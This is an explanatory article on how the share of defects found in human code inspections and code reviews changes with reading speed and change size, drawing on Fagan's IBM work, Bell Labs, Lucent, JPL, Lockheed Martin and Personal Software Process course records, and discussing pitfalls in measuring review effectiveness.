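# How Code Inspection Effectiveness Falls as Change Size and Review Speed Grow

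## What code inspection is and how its effectiveness is measured

In code inspection, people, usually the programmer's colleagues, read a program's code to find defects before the program goes into use. IBM formalized inspection in the 1970s, and a less formal practice, code review, is now routine in companies and open-source projects. Studies of both report that readers find a smaller share of the defects when they read faster or review more lines at once.

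Suppose a reviewer has one hour to read a change, which is a set of edits a colleague wants to make to a program. The reviewer can spend 36 seconds on each line if the change has 100 lines, nine seconds if it has 400, and less than two if it has 2,000. If the code has 25 defects per thousand lines, these changes contain an average of 2.5, 10 and 50 defects respectively. Measuring the share of defects the reviewer finds requires a count of those the reviewer missed, which is hard to get.

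### Fagan's inspection

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out the procedure that later authors usually mean by "inspection". Four people make a good-sized team. The moderator, a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project, schedules and leads the inspection. The designer produced the program's design, the coder turned it into code, and the tester writes or runs the program's tests. The team inspects the code after it compiles cleanly and before anyone tests it.

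An inspection has five operations. An overview acquaints the team with the design, though Fagan thought this unnecessary for code inspections. In preparation, each participant individually studies the documentation, along with checklists and a ranking of error types from recent inspections. For the meeting, the moderator picks a reader, usually the coder, who paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others ask questions, and the team pursues each question only until it recognises an error. The moderator notes the error's type and severity, and the reading continues, because Fagan ruled out looking for solutions at this stage. In rework, the designer or coder fixes the errors. In the follow-up, the moderator checks that every issue is resolved, and if the rework changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all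 of it again.

Later evidence suggests that reviewers find most defects during preparation, although Fagan expected preparation to reveal only a few and the meeting to reveal most. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) cites a study of 50 design inspections in which only about 5 per cent of the defects were first found in the meeting. The distinction between preparation and meeting also matters for measurement, because "review rate" can refer to the speed of either one, and a team may do them at different speeds.

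### Code review in a tool

Code review today usually takes place without a meeting. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of studies published from 2013 to 2025, describes a general six-step workflow: a developer submits a change, one or more reviewers receive it, they comment on it, the developer revises the code and replies, a reviewer approves the result, and the developer merges it into the main code. These steps take place in a tool such as GitHub, GitLab or Gerrit. In open-source projects, according to *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, the reviewers are experts who read small changes in their own area, each at a time that suits them.

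Several informal practices fall between formal inspection and tool-based review, such as looking over the author's shoulder or passing files round by e-mail. *Five Types of Review*, a chapter of *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, claims that lighter methods uncover as many defects as formal inspection in much less time. Its author worked for a company that sells a review tool, and discloses this.

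Fagan's inspections and tool-based reviews differ in who controls the reading, which is important for a study of speed and size. Fagan's reader sets one pace for the whole team and covers every branch, while a reviewer using a tool chooses their own speed and can approve lines without reading them. Fagan's team also inspected a newly written module, whereas the modern reviewer sees edits to existing code and may have to read a good deal of unchanged code to understand them. Reading speeds from Fagan's inspections at IBM therefore do not carry over directly to a pull request, the form in which GitHub presents a change for review.

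### The measures

In the earlier example of the 400-line change, the reviewer spends the full hour on it and reports six defects. Over the following year, testing and use reveal four more that the reviewer missed. The table applies each measure to this case. LOC stands for lines of code, and KLOC for a thousand lines of code.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change size | lines put before the reviewer | 400 LOC, or 0.4 KLOC |
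| Review rate | lines ÷ hours | 400 LOC per hour |
| Review rate, inverse unit | hours ÷ KLOC | 2.5 hours per KLOC |
| Detection rate | defects found ÷ hours | 6 per hour |
| Defect density found | defects found ÷ KLOC | 15 per KLOC |
| Effectiveness | defects found ÷ all defects later known to have been present | 6 of 10, or 60% |

Fagan called effectiveness "error detection efficiency", and others call it "yield" or "defect removal effectiveness". Work on costs often expresses speed inversely, as staff-hours per thousand lines of code (KLOC). *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports a mean preparation time for code inspections of 6.49 staff-hours per KLOC, or about 154 lines per staff-hour.

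Code size and review rate depend on which lines are counted. Fagan counted executable instructions and declarations but not comments. SmartBear's review tool Collaborator counts every line of text, including comments and blank lines, according to its documentation, *Metrics*. Collaborator also offers one review rate for changed lines and another for all lines in the uploaded files, so an hour spent on 40 edited lines in a 1,000-line file can appear as 40 or 1,000 LOC per hour.

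Fagan measured review speed per hour of clock time, while SmartBear measures it per hour of each person's time. At the pace Fagan gave for inspecting systems code, 150 lines an hour, a meeting of four people covers fewer than 40 lines per person-hour. The recorded times are also doubtful. When SmartBear gave reviewers stopwatches, people forgot to start or stop them, and some adjusted their figures to look fast. The company now estimates time from server activity, with an error it puts at about 15 per cent.

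A simple identity links three of the measures:

defect density found = detection rate ÷ review rate

In the example, 6 defects per hour divided by 0.4 KLOC per hour gives 15 defects per KLOC. The hours cancel, so the identity holds for any review. If the reviewer reads five times as fast, at 2,000 lines per hour, and still finds 6 defects per hour, the density found falls to 3 per KLOC. To keep it at 15, the reviewer would have to find 30 defects per hour. A chart of density found against reading speed therefore slopes downward even when the number of defects found per hour is constant, and the empirical question is how much that number rises as the reviewer speeds up.

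The detection rate is a poor target for the same reason. The 100-line change contains only two or three defects, so a slow reader who finds them all has perfect effectiveness but still scores badly on defects per hour.

### Why density found is a poor substitute

People who rely on a review want to know what defects it missed, and only effectiveness helps answer that. Many studies instead use the density of defects found, which is much easier to obtain because it requires only the review's own records. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on the Cisco study behind a well-known limit of 200 to 400 lines, explicitly suggests treating defect density as a measure of "review effectiveness".

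The substitution works only if all the code under comparison contains defects at about the same density. In the 2,000-line change, the reviewer found six defects, or 3 per KLOC. Effectiveness was 12 per cent if the change held 50 defects, but 100 per cent if most of its lines merely renamed a variable and it held only those six. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) point out in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* that a high count can mean a good review or bad code. SmartBear gives densities as low as 5 per KLOC for mature, stable code and 100 to 200 for new code by junior developers. Differences that large can easily outweigh the effect of reading speed.

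Size brings a further trap, because lines of code appear on both axes when someone plots defects per line against lines. The blog Shape of Code, in *Plotting artifacts when the axis involves lines of code* (2019), gives fault density against size as perhaps the commonest case of this artefact. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, quote a formula for its strength. Let *c* be the relative spread of a quantity, its standard deviation divided by its mean. If defect counts and sizes are entirely uncorrelated, the correlation between density and size is still roughly

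r ≈ −c(size) ÷ √(c(defects)² + c(size)²)

If defect count and change size are unrelated but have equal relative spreads, defect density still has a strong negative correlation with size, about −0.7. The correlation disappears if defects rise in strict proportion to size.

El-Emam and colleagues wrote about how faults are distributed over software components, where the artefact of plotting defect density against size invalidates the claim that small components are worse. The artefact is less damaging for reviews. If reviewers report the same number of defects regardless of a change's length, and longer changes contain more defects, then reviewers miss more defects in longer changes. But a chart of density against size cannot show that longer changes contain more defects, so that requires evidence from outside the review.

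### Finding out what the reviewer missed

Fagan's formula divides the number of errors an inspection finds by the total in the product before inspection, which is never known. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, describes the usual solution, which is to stop counting at an agreed point, either the end of acceptance testing or after six months or a year of use. The cut-off affects the result. If two of the four missed defects in the example appeared in testing and the other two within a year of use, effectiveness was 75 per cent at the end of testing and 60 per cent after a year. Paulk reports that published figures for reviews range from 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. Some of that spread may come from differences in the cut-off and in what counts as a defect.

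Porter and colleagues followed 88 inspections of a compiler over 18 months at Lucent Technologies and needed results while the project was still under way. They considered three ways to approximate inspection effectiveness. One was the density of defects found, which was always available but which they judged inaccurate because it assumes that all code has the same defect density. Another was to track the code through testing and field use. This would be the most accurate, but the data would arrive long after the project ended, and it can be hard to tell an original mistake from one introduced by a later enhancement.

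The remaining candidate was capture-recapture, which biologists devised to count wild animals. It estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between independent reviewers' findings. If one reviewer finds six defects and another finds five, with three in common, the second has caught half of what the first found. If the second reviewer also caught half of all the defects, the total is about ten. The estimate is unreliable when some defects are much easier to see than others, or when the overlap is tiny. Inspectors at Lucent often found completely different sets of defects, so Porter and colleagues dropped the method. They used the density of defects found instead, after discarding reports that concerned only coding style or needed no change to the code.

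An experimenter can get around not knowing the total number of defects by planting some, or by choosing code whose defects are already known, and then measuring what fraction of those defects each reader finds. Such tests are artificial, because planted defects may be easier or harder to spot than the ones programmers make, and the readers know they are being tested.

### Three claims that often run together

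The advice to "review less code, more slowly" combines three claims, each with its own remedy. If reading too fast makes inspection less effective, reviewers need more time per line. If large changes do, authors should split them. If long sessions do, reviewers need breaks.

The claims are easy to confuse because size equals rate multiplied by time. If every change gets one hour, the largest change, at 2,000 lines, is also read the fastest. If the rate is instead fixed at 200 lines per hour, the three changes take half an hour, two hours and ten hours, so fatigue rises with size. Practical rules also combine size, rate and time. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) recommends 100 to 200 lines per hour, a speed that follows from a two-hour limit and a typical module of 200 to 400 lines.

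The claim that faster reading finds fewer defects per line is the easiest of the three to test. An experimenter can give reviewers the same code, with known defects, and randomly assign their time limits. Company records can show whether fast reviews find fewer defects, but not whether speed is the cause, because in ordinary work reviewers choose their own speed and may well hurry through simple code that has few defects.

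The claim about size is that reviewers read a large change less well than a small one even at the same speed, perhaps because they have to keep more of it in mind. A clean test would present the same code once as a single change and once as several small ones, with equal time per line and the same breaks. Such tests were scarce for a long time. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* calls it surprising that experimenters had not varied module size systematically, while reading rates had received more attention. Project histories record many changes of every size and the defects found later, but large changes also differ from small ones in purpose and difficulty, and would leave more defects behind even if reviewers read them equally well.

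Fagan observed that most teams became less efficient after two hours of inspection and recovered after a different activity, and he advised sessions of no more than two hours, with at most two a day. Time-stamped defect reports could show a decline caused by fatigue. They could also show a decline when nobody is tired, because the defects found late in preparation are usually harder to find, as Laitenberger and colleagues note. An experimenter can separate the effect of fatigue from that of defect difficulty by changing the order of the files, so that some reviewers read a given file at the start of the session and others read it at the end.

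## Records from industrial inspection programmes

The best-known limits on reading speed began as figures for scheduling. In the 1976 article, Fagan listed a rate of progress for each step of an inspection, including 125 lines of code per hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. In a footnote, he restricted these rates to systems programming, such as work on operating systems. He called them conservative and added that comparable rates for applications programs were much higher. A manager could start with these rates and replace them as the project built up its own history.

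The article reports no trial in which teams read comparable code at different speeds. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that his team spent three and a half years changing the procedure on live IBM products, measuring the effect, interviewing the people involved and repeating the cycle until the results stopped improving. The changes he names concern the number of inspectors and their roles. He also did not publish measurements to support the two-hour limit on sessions.

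At 150 lines an hour, a meeting held to the two-hour limit can cover at most 300 lines. Inspecting at this pace takes a lot of staff time. Four people who prepare at 125 lines an hour and meet at 150 need about 59 staff-hours for every thousand lines, not counting the time to correct errors.

IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for customers, includes the same two rates in a table for estimating schedules. It tells each site to build its own table, because applications teams had worked at much higher rates. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, part of the agency's current software handbook, similarly advises moderators to plan meetings of no more than two hours using their own organisation's reading rates, or general recommendations if it has none.

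### Faster inspections of applications programs

Fagan's article also describes a program that a team inspected several times faster. Two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote it in 1975 in COBOL, a language for business software, and it had 4,439 statements in eight modules. Three to five people inspected the design and then the code. They prepared for the code inspection at 709 statements per hour and covered 539 per hour in the meeting, so a two-hour session could cover more than a thousand statements. The design and code inspections together found 82 per cent of the errors known after six months of use. Testing found the rest, and users found none. In a systems programming case Fagan also mentions, the two inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

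The Aetna case rules out 150 lines per hour as a speed above which inspection fails on any code. It does not show that speed made no difference at Aetna, because nobody inspected the same program slowly, and a slower team might have found some of the remaining 18 per cent. The 82 per cent also covers two inspections. Fagan's table gives 38 errors for both inspections and 8 for testing. If the design inspection found 19 of the 38, the code inspection found 19 of the 27 that were left, or 70 per cent. (The table's heading makes these counts per thousand statements, while Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, read them as totals. The percentages are the same either way.)

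Inspections went more slowly on PRS, an applications project inside IBM that produced about 6,250 statements and is described in the company's 1978 manual. Its inspectors prepared at 125 lines per hour, the same as Fagan's rate for systems code, and covered 225 lines per hour in the meeting. Preparation speeds for two applications programs therefore differed almost sixfold, so the division into systems and applications code does not explain much of the difference.

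PRS also kept unusually full error counts. Code inspections found 94 major errors, unit and system tests found 52 more errors, and the first six months of operation revealed none. The code inspections therefore found 64 per cent of these errors. Counting the 147 minor errors they also found raises the figure to 82 per cent, so the result depends on which errors are included.

The PRS report also notes that most modules fitted on a page but several had up to 200 statements, a contrast that was very evident in the meetings. It suggests that the large modules may be why preparation for the code inspections was so slow. If so, these inspectors handled larger modules by slowing down, which a fixed schedule would not have allowed.

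*Advances in software inspections* (Fagan, 1986) presented further cases, and Briand and colleagues give the results of several. Inspections found 93 per cent of the defects in a 6,271-line IBM program, and over 50 per cent in two projects that had no trained moderators. Briand and colleagues also quote hours per thousand lines for two other organisations, which the table below converts to lines per hour.

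| Project or organisation | Preparation, LOC per hour | Meeting, LOC per hour | Share of known defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM systems programming | 125 (planned) | 150 (planned) | about two-thirds in one case, design and code |
| Aetna COBOL program | 709 | 539 | 82%, design and code |
| IBM's PRS project | 125 | 225 | 72% of major errors, design and code |
| Warehouse-inventory system | 127 | 227 | not given |
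| Government-systems developer | 204 | 301 | not given |
| Bull, microprocessor code | not given | not given | about 70%, code only, to the end of system test |

Only the first three rows have both a speed and a share of defects found, and the fastest team found the highest share. The cases are too few, and their programs and ways of counting too different, to tell whether speed helped or hurt. The comparison does show that a rate from one organisation is a poor guide to another.

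### Predicting effectiveness from effort

Fagan suggested using inspection results to estimate how many errors remained. If inspections usually find half the errors and one inspection finds ten, about ten are left. The estimate assumes that inspections are about equally effective, which is doubtful if some teams hurry.

Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories replaced the fixed percentage for inspection effectiveness with one that depended on effort. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) relates the share of errors an inspection finds to the effort the team spent per thousand lines. The data came from several hundred inspections and later testing. If the model gives 60 per cent for the hours a team spent, and the team found 12 errors in a thousand lines, the code had about 20 errors before the inspection and about eight remain. A manager can use that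 estimate to decide whether to inspect the code again or start testing.

Bell Labs used the model to recommend a level of preparation and a meeting speed. These recommendations had a better basis than Fagan's table, because later testing had revealed some of the errors that inspectors missed. But the model does not account for how attentive a team was during the hours it logged.

Other Bell Labs work drew on more than 900 inspections of the software for 5ESS, a telephone switch. *Using Statistical Techniques to Improve the Code Inspection Process* (1989) analyses how much preparation inspectors needed, how fast they should go, and how the density of errors found varied between inspections. Bell Labs had presented this analysis in 1987, in *Code Inspection Management Using Statistical Control Limits*. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, the 1987 paper showed that the variance of defect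 density was inversely proportional to the size of the code unit. They advise caution about this result because size appears on both sides of the equation.

Chance alone would produce this pattern. Suppose inspectors find errors independently, at an average of *d* per line. The number found in *n* lines then has a variance of about *dn*, and the density has a variance of

*dn* ÷ *n*² = *d* ÷ *n*

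At 20 errors per thousand lines, a 100-line unit should show a density of 20 give or take 14, and a 1,000-line unit 20 give or take 4.5. A manager who uses density to pick out suspect inspections therefore needs wider limits for small units. The wider spread among small units is not evidence of how well anyone read them.

The 5ESS project introduced inspections in 1983. *Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspections* (1990) reports that the density of coding errors found in later phases fell with each release. The developers had also received training and devised their own improvements, so the fall cannot be attributed to reading speed. Laitenberger and colleagues cite the paper as also finding that the effective inspections were those that met the recommended preparation effort, and that larger units tended to get less preparation relative to their size.

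Very large inspection units were probably uncommon at Bell Labs. Porter, Siy and Votta (*A Review of Software Inspections*, 1995) estimate that a typical 5ESS release needed about 1,500 inspections for half a million added or changed lines, or about 330 lines per inspection. They also estimate that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70.

An explicit formula is available from another company, Lockheed Martin. McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, models effectiveness as a straight line:

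effectiveness = 1 − 0.00075 × *R*

In McCann's model, inspectors who prepare at 91 lines per labour-hour find 93 per cent of the defects. They find 78 per cent at 300 lines and half at 667. McCann based the model on the inspection, test and cost records of one project. Those records are proprietary, so the published figures come from simulated data with the same characteristics.

McCann then looked for the cheapest speed. Leaving out the fixed overheads, the cost of each line in staff-hours is

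cost = *D* ÷ *R* + *T* × *I* × *m* × *R* + a constant

The first term is the labour of inspecting, which falls as people read faster. *D* is 4, the ratio of total inspection labour to preparation labour. The second term is the extra cost of the defects they miss. *T* is the 16 hours by which fixing a defect in testing exceeds fixing it after an inspection, *I* is 0.04 defects per line, and *m* is the slope of 0.00075. The sum is lowest where the two terms are equal:

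*R* = √(*D* ÷ (*T* × *I* × *m*)) ≈ 91 lines per labour-hour

McCann's project teams inspected about 300 lines per hour on average. For a 600-line inspection, slowing to 91 lines per hour would add 18 person-hours of inspection and save 60 person-hours of later work.

The optimum of 91 gives only limited support to Fagan's 125, because it depends on how much extra work a missed defect causes as much as on inspectors' attention. If a missed defect added only four hours of work, the best speed would double to 183 and inspectors would find 86 per cent of the defects. The comparison also depends on whether *R* counts the whole team's preparation time. If it does, four people working at the optimum would each read about 365 lines an hour. Breaking even is clearly a weak test of an inspection. McCann calculates that inspections of 200 lines save at least as much time as they take at speeds up to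 1,306 lines per labour-hour, but at that top speed the formula predicts that they find only 2 per cent of the defects.

### The amount inspected at one time

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs uncrewed space missions for NASA, introduced inspections in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, examined 203 inspections from the first three years. The average inspection had about five participants, covered 35 pages, and found 4 major and 13 minor defects. Inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page, especially minor ones.

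Only 34 of the 203 inspections covered source code, so this result is more about documents than code. The curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted to the densities for the four kinds of development work gives about 1.7 defects per page for requirements and 0.3 for code. If the longer inspections contained more code, density would fall with length even if the inspectors read every page equally well. The chart of density against pages pools all the types, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

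Size and speed are also inseparable in the JPL data, because JPL limited meetings to two hours. Kelly and colleagues attribute the same result to the meeting's pace in one place and to the number of pages in another. They left out 11 inspections that broke JPL's rules. One of the rules set a range for pages per meeting, so some of the fastest inspections may be missing.

In the JPL report, Kelly and colleagues cite a 1981 IBM technical report by Buck for the finding that defect counts fell as the amount of code to be inspected rose. A fall in the count would be stronger evidence than a fall in density, because density can fall simply from dividing by a larger size. However, Kelly and colleagues write in their conclusions that more pages reduce "the number of defects found", although their chart shows defects per page. They may also have reported a fall in density as a fall in count when summarising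 Buck.

A larger set of code reviews comes from Lucent's optical-networking centre in Nuremberg, where Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 reviews, 101 of them of code. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, far more than the 300 that Fagan's figures allow for a session. Most reviews had three reviewers, who would have needed about 35 staff-hours to prepare for a review of that size at 125 lines an hour each, but reviewers at Lucent usually spent between two and eight hours in total.

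The analysis treated size as a possible cause of both preparation effort and defects found, and effort as a further cause of defects found. Laitenberger and colleagues took logarithms of all three, to allow for diminishing returns, and estimated each link by regression. The strengths are in standard deviations, so that 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the cause goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the effect. For code reviews they found:

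- size to preparation effort: 0.29
- preparation effort to defects found: 0.56
- size to defects found, with effort held constant: 0.13, not statistically significant

The total effect of size on the number of defects found is 0.29, the sum of its direct effect (0.13) and its indirect effect through effort (0.29 × 0.56). Effort therefore predicted the number of defects found about twice as well as size did. Effort was also the better predictor in specification and design reviews, although the two were almost equal for design.

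The weak link between size and effort may be the most important finding here. A correlation of 0.29 means that size accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in preparation effort. Reviewers spent far less than three times as long on a file three times the length, so they must have read the larger files faster. Laitenberger and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the weak link, since what they knew of the process ruled out a cap on the number of reviewers. The data fit the view that large reviews do badly because they get too little time per line. But the study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so nobody knows how many remained in the large files.

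### Why teams read at different speeds

In all these programmes the inspectors or their managers decided how long to spend, and their reasons affect the results. Suppose a team reads simple code with 5 defects per thousand lines at 400 lines an hour, and intricate code with 30 per thousand at 100 lines an hour. If it finds 60 per cent of the defects in both, it finds 3 defects per thousand lines in the fast inspections and 18 in the slow ones. A chart of defects found per thousand lines against speed would show a sixfold drop, even though the team found the same share of defects at both speeds.

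The bias can also understate the harm of speed if defects in intricate code are harder to see. Teams that slow down for such code could then have lower effectiveness than teams that hurry through simple code, even if slowing down helped. This may affect records that include effectiveness, while records that include only density probably overstate the harm.

Defects can also lengthen preparation time. A reviewer who keeps finding problems has more to work out and write down, so hours and defects would rise together even if extra hours revealed nothing new. This could account for part of the 0.56 at Lucent. Deadlines also complicate this, because a team short of time may have written the code in a hurry too.

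Statistical adjustment can correct for some of this if the records describe the code and the people well enough, but they seldom do. Laitenberger and colleagues had no data on whether a file was new or modified, a difference they thought could explain much of the remaining variation. In a randomised experiment at Lucent, changing the team size and the number of sessions had no significant effect on defect detection. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found that these changes left a large amount of variance unexplained.

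### Counting the defects that inspectors missed

Many companies never tried to measure effectiveness. At Bell-Northern Research, Russell (1991) followed inspections for two years and reported about one defect found per staff-hour, a rate that does not show how effective the inspections were. He calculated that each hour of inspection saved 33 hours of maintenance. Porter and colleagues object that this calculation assumes every defect would otherwise have reached customers, when testing would have caught some.

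Weller (1993) reports inspection effectiveness for a team at Bull that was rewriting the code of a control microprocessor. Inspections found about 70 per cent of the defects detected by the end of system test, a count that excludes any found later. The developers had at first decided not to inspect the rewritten code, but changed their minds when testing took six hours per failure. Inspections then found defects in less than an hour each. This is good evidence for inspecting code, but it does not show how fast to inspect it.

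Even where defects found after inspection are on record, the measured effectiveness of inspection depends on which defects are counted. Porter and colleagues describe a Hewlett-Packard project in which inspections found 12 critical and 78 noncritical defects, and unit and module testing found another 51. The inspections therefore found 90 of all 141 defects, or 64 per cent. If the 78 noncritical defects are excluded, the inspections found 12 of 63, or 19 per cent. Briand and colleagues quote the lower figure as the effectiveness for defects that testing could also have found. In another set of more than 100 industrial inspections, 60 per cent of the issues recorded in meetings did not affect how the software behaved, so testing would not have revealed any issues of this kind that the inspectors missed.

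A team that reads quickly may still notice misleading comments and poor names while missing logic errors, and a total that counts both kinds of defect together would hide this. To detect the difference, a company would have to record the speed of each inspection, sort the defects by kind, and trace those found later back to the inspection that missed them. Few did, although Paulk's data from a high-maturity project include the defects that reviews missed. The published results probably also overstate how well inspection works in general, because they come from companies that had some success with it, as Briand and colleagues expect of the figures they collected.

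## Reviews in which the missed defects were also counted

Few companies recorded the defects their reviewers missed, but a training course for programmers has produced thousands of such records since 1993. The course teaches the Personal Software Process (PSP), which Watts Humphrey devised at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to help programmers measure and improve their own work.

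### The Personal Software Process

In the version of the course that most of this research uses, each student writes ten small programs, such as one that fits a regression line to a set of numbers. Every program goes through planning, design, coding, compiling, testing and a look back at the results. From the seventh program on, students also review their own work alone, checking the design before they write the code and the code before they compile it.

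Students log the minutes they spend in each phase, excluding interruptions, according to the Software Engineering Institute. For each defect, they record the phases in which they introduced and removed it and how long they took to fix it. If a student introduced a defect while coding and removed it while testing, the code review must have missed it.

Suppose a student reviews a 100-line program and finds two defects. Compiling then reveals one more and testing another, so the review found two of the four known defects and its effectiveness is 50 per cent. Defects still in the program when the student hands it in aren't counted, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

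### Fast and slow reviews compared

Paulk analysed records of 10,347 course assignments by 1,345 students, from courses held between 1994 and 2001. To study effectiveness, he used the programs written in C and C++ and excluded reviews of programs that had no known defects at the time. He divided the reviews at 200 lines per hour, a widely recommended upper limit for inspections. For design reviews, he measured speed by the number of lines in the finished program.

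| Reviews | Share found, faster than 200 LOC per hour | Share found, 200 LOC per hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in C | 42% | 52–53% |
| Code, in C++ | 44% | 53–55% |
| Design, for C programs | 48% | 67% |
| Design, for C++ programs | 50% | 57–60% |

The ranges show the results with and without a few extreme cases. The slower code reviews found about 10 percentage points more of the defects in both languages, a statistically significant difference. For C, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 16 points. The difference in design reviews was significant only for C programs.

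*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) reports similar results for 371 and 246 PSP programs. Students who kept to 200 lines per hour found over half of the defects when reviewing code and almost two-thirds when reviewing designs. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the programs seem to come largely from the same course records.

These averages do not show that effectiveness drops abruptly at 200 lines per hour. If effectiveness declines steadily as speed rises, slow reviews will do better on average than fast ones whatever cutoff the researcher chooses. Paulk plotted effectiveness against review time and found no clear point at which performance improved. His figures also imply that students exceeded the limit of 200 lines per hour in about 420 of the 613 code reviews in C.

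### What an extra hour adds

Paulk also estimated the effect of speed without dividing the reviews into two groups. For code reviews he fitted the equation

effectiveness = *a* + *b*₁ × ability + *b*₂ × program size + *b*₃ × coding time + *b*₄ × review time

Both times are in hours per KLOC. Ability is the student's average defect density in testing on the first three programs, before the course introduced reviews. The estimates of *b*₄ range from 0.02 to 0.04, so each extra hour of review per KLOC goes with a rise in effectiveness of 2 to 4 percentage points.

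Because the equation uses hours per KLOC, halving the speed does not always give the same gain:

| Change in speed, LOC per hour | Extra hours per KLOC | Predicted gain in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 400 | 1.25 | 2.5 to 5 points |
| 400 to 200 | 2.5 | 5 to 10 points |
| 200 to 100 | 5 | 10 to 20 points |

McCann's formula for inspections is linear in lines per hour, so slowing from 400 to 200 lines per hour adds 15 points and slowing from 200 to 100 adds 7.5. The two formulas give fairly similar total gains between 400 and 100, but most of the gain falls in different parts of that range, so someone using them to find the best speed would reach different conclusions.

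An extra hour is also less productive than the hours before it. *The Personal Software Process, Experiences from Denmark* (2019) reports a median of 48 defects per KLOC for the later course programs, counting all phases. Suppose 40 of these remain when the code review starts. A student who reads 200 lines per hour and catches half the defects would find four per hour. By Paulk's estimate, the student would find about one more in the next hour.

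Program size had no significant effect. According to the confidence intervals, a 100-line difference in size could change effectiveness by at most about 3 points in either direction. This is useful evidence that, with review time per line held constant, students did not review the somewhat longer exercises much worse. It is only weak evidence about changes of thousands of lines, because the course has no programs that large.

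The equation explains only about 8 to 10 per cent of the variance in code-review effectiveness, and 2 to 5 per cent for design reviews. Much of the rest may be due to chance. If a program has four defects and the student has an even chance of finding each one, measured effectiveness will have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across reviews. In Paulk's data for C it was about 30 points, so chance of this kind would account for about 70 per cent of the variance. The weak fit therefore does not show that speed is unimportant, but the speed of a single review is a poor guide to how many defects it missed.

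### Time spent on corrections

The review times in these records include time spent correcting defects as well as reading. Vallespir and Nichols (2016) explain in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* that students log all their time to the current phase, including the time to correct any defects they remove in it. Students who find more defects therefore log longer reviews, even if they read no more slowly.

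Suppose two students each read 100 lines in 20 minutes, or 300 lines per hour. The first finds no defects. The second finds four and takes five minutes to correct each, so the logged time is 40 minutes, or 150 lines per hour. Paulk's comparison would class the first review as fast and the second as slow, although both students read at the same speed. Five minutes per correction is realistic for professional work. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports an average of 0.09 hours, or about five minutes, per defect in personal code reviews at two companies.

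A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose reading speed has no effect at all, and each thousand lines has 40 defects that take 0.09 hours each to correct. Correcting all of them takes 3.6 hours. The regression would still give a slope of about

3.6 × variance of effectiveness ÷ variance of logged review time ≈ 3.6 × 0.09 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.04

The variance of 8 is an estimate from the standard error of Paulk's slope. A slope of 0.04 matches the steepest he found. Students may correct small exercises faster than professionals correct real products, and at two minutes per defect the slope would be about 0.015. Correction time could therefore explain a good part or all of the apparent benefit of slow reading.

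### Differences between students

Careful students may also read slowly and search well, in which case slow reviews would look better than they are. Paulk's regression includes a measure of ability, but it treats several programs by one student as if different people had written them. He therefore also used mixed models, which take account of the fact that one student's results tend to resemble each other. One of them gives each student a personal baseline and a personal rate of improvement:

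ln(defect density in testing) = (β₀ + *s*ᵢ) + (β₁ + *d*ᵢ) × assignment number + error

Here β₀ and β₁ are the average baseline and trend for all students, and *s*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are how far student *i* differs from each. A student who leaves many defects in every program gets a high *s*ᵢ. A student's early results helped to predict quality, but years of experience and academic degrees did not.

Other mixed models in the dissertation include review speed. In the simpler versions, doubling the code-review time per line was associated with 12 to 14 per cent fewer defects per KLOC in testing. This is better evidence than the regression on effectiveness, because these models control for the density of defects that students found in review and so, roughly, for how much they corrected. If the number of missed defects falls by the same proportion, a student who finds half the defects would find only about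 56 or 57 per cent after doubling the time.

Kemerer and Paulk used regression and mixed models, and found that review speed remained significant after they allowed for ability. Neither method completely removes the effect of ability, because the models compare students with one another as well as comparing each student's fast and slow reviews. If careful students choose to read slowly, part of their advantage will still look like an effect of slow reading.

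### Limits of the course exercises

The course has an important advantage over company records because everyone writes programs to the same specifications. A company team may hurry through code because it is simple. A student's solution can still be unusually complicated, but the task varies much less than in a company.

One difference between the exercises and ordinary code review is that students review their code before compiling it, so the defects include slips that a compiler would catch. *Experience Searching for Causal Factors in Personal Process Student Data* (Nichols and Konrad, 2018) reports that instructors asked students to turn off automatic checking in their editors so that these errors would show up in the compile phase. Fagan's inspectors, in contrast, worked on code that had compiled cleanly. If slow reading mainly helps students find errors such as missing semicolons, it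 would raise effectiveness on the course but do little for a reviewer of code that already compiles.

Reading one's own code also differs from reading someone else's. The author already knows what the code is for, which should make fast reading easier. But Vallespir and Nichols point out that authors tend to see what they expect to see, and advise taking a break of between an hour and a day before the review.

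The recommended reading method also affects what "200 lines per hour" means. Vallespir and Nichols tell programmers to keep a checklist of their own habitual mistakes and read the whole program once for each item. With five items on the list, a programmer who reviews at 200 lines per hour overall reads at 1,000 lines per hour on each pass, five times as fast as a colleague who reads a change once at 200 lines per hour.

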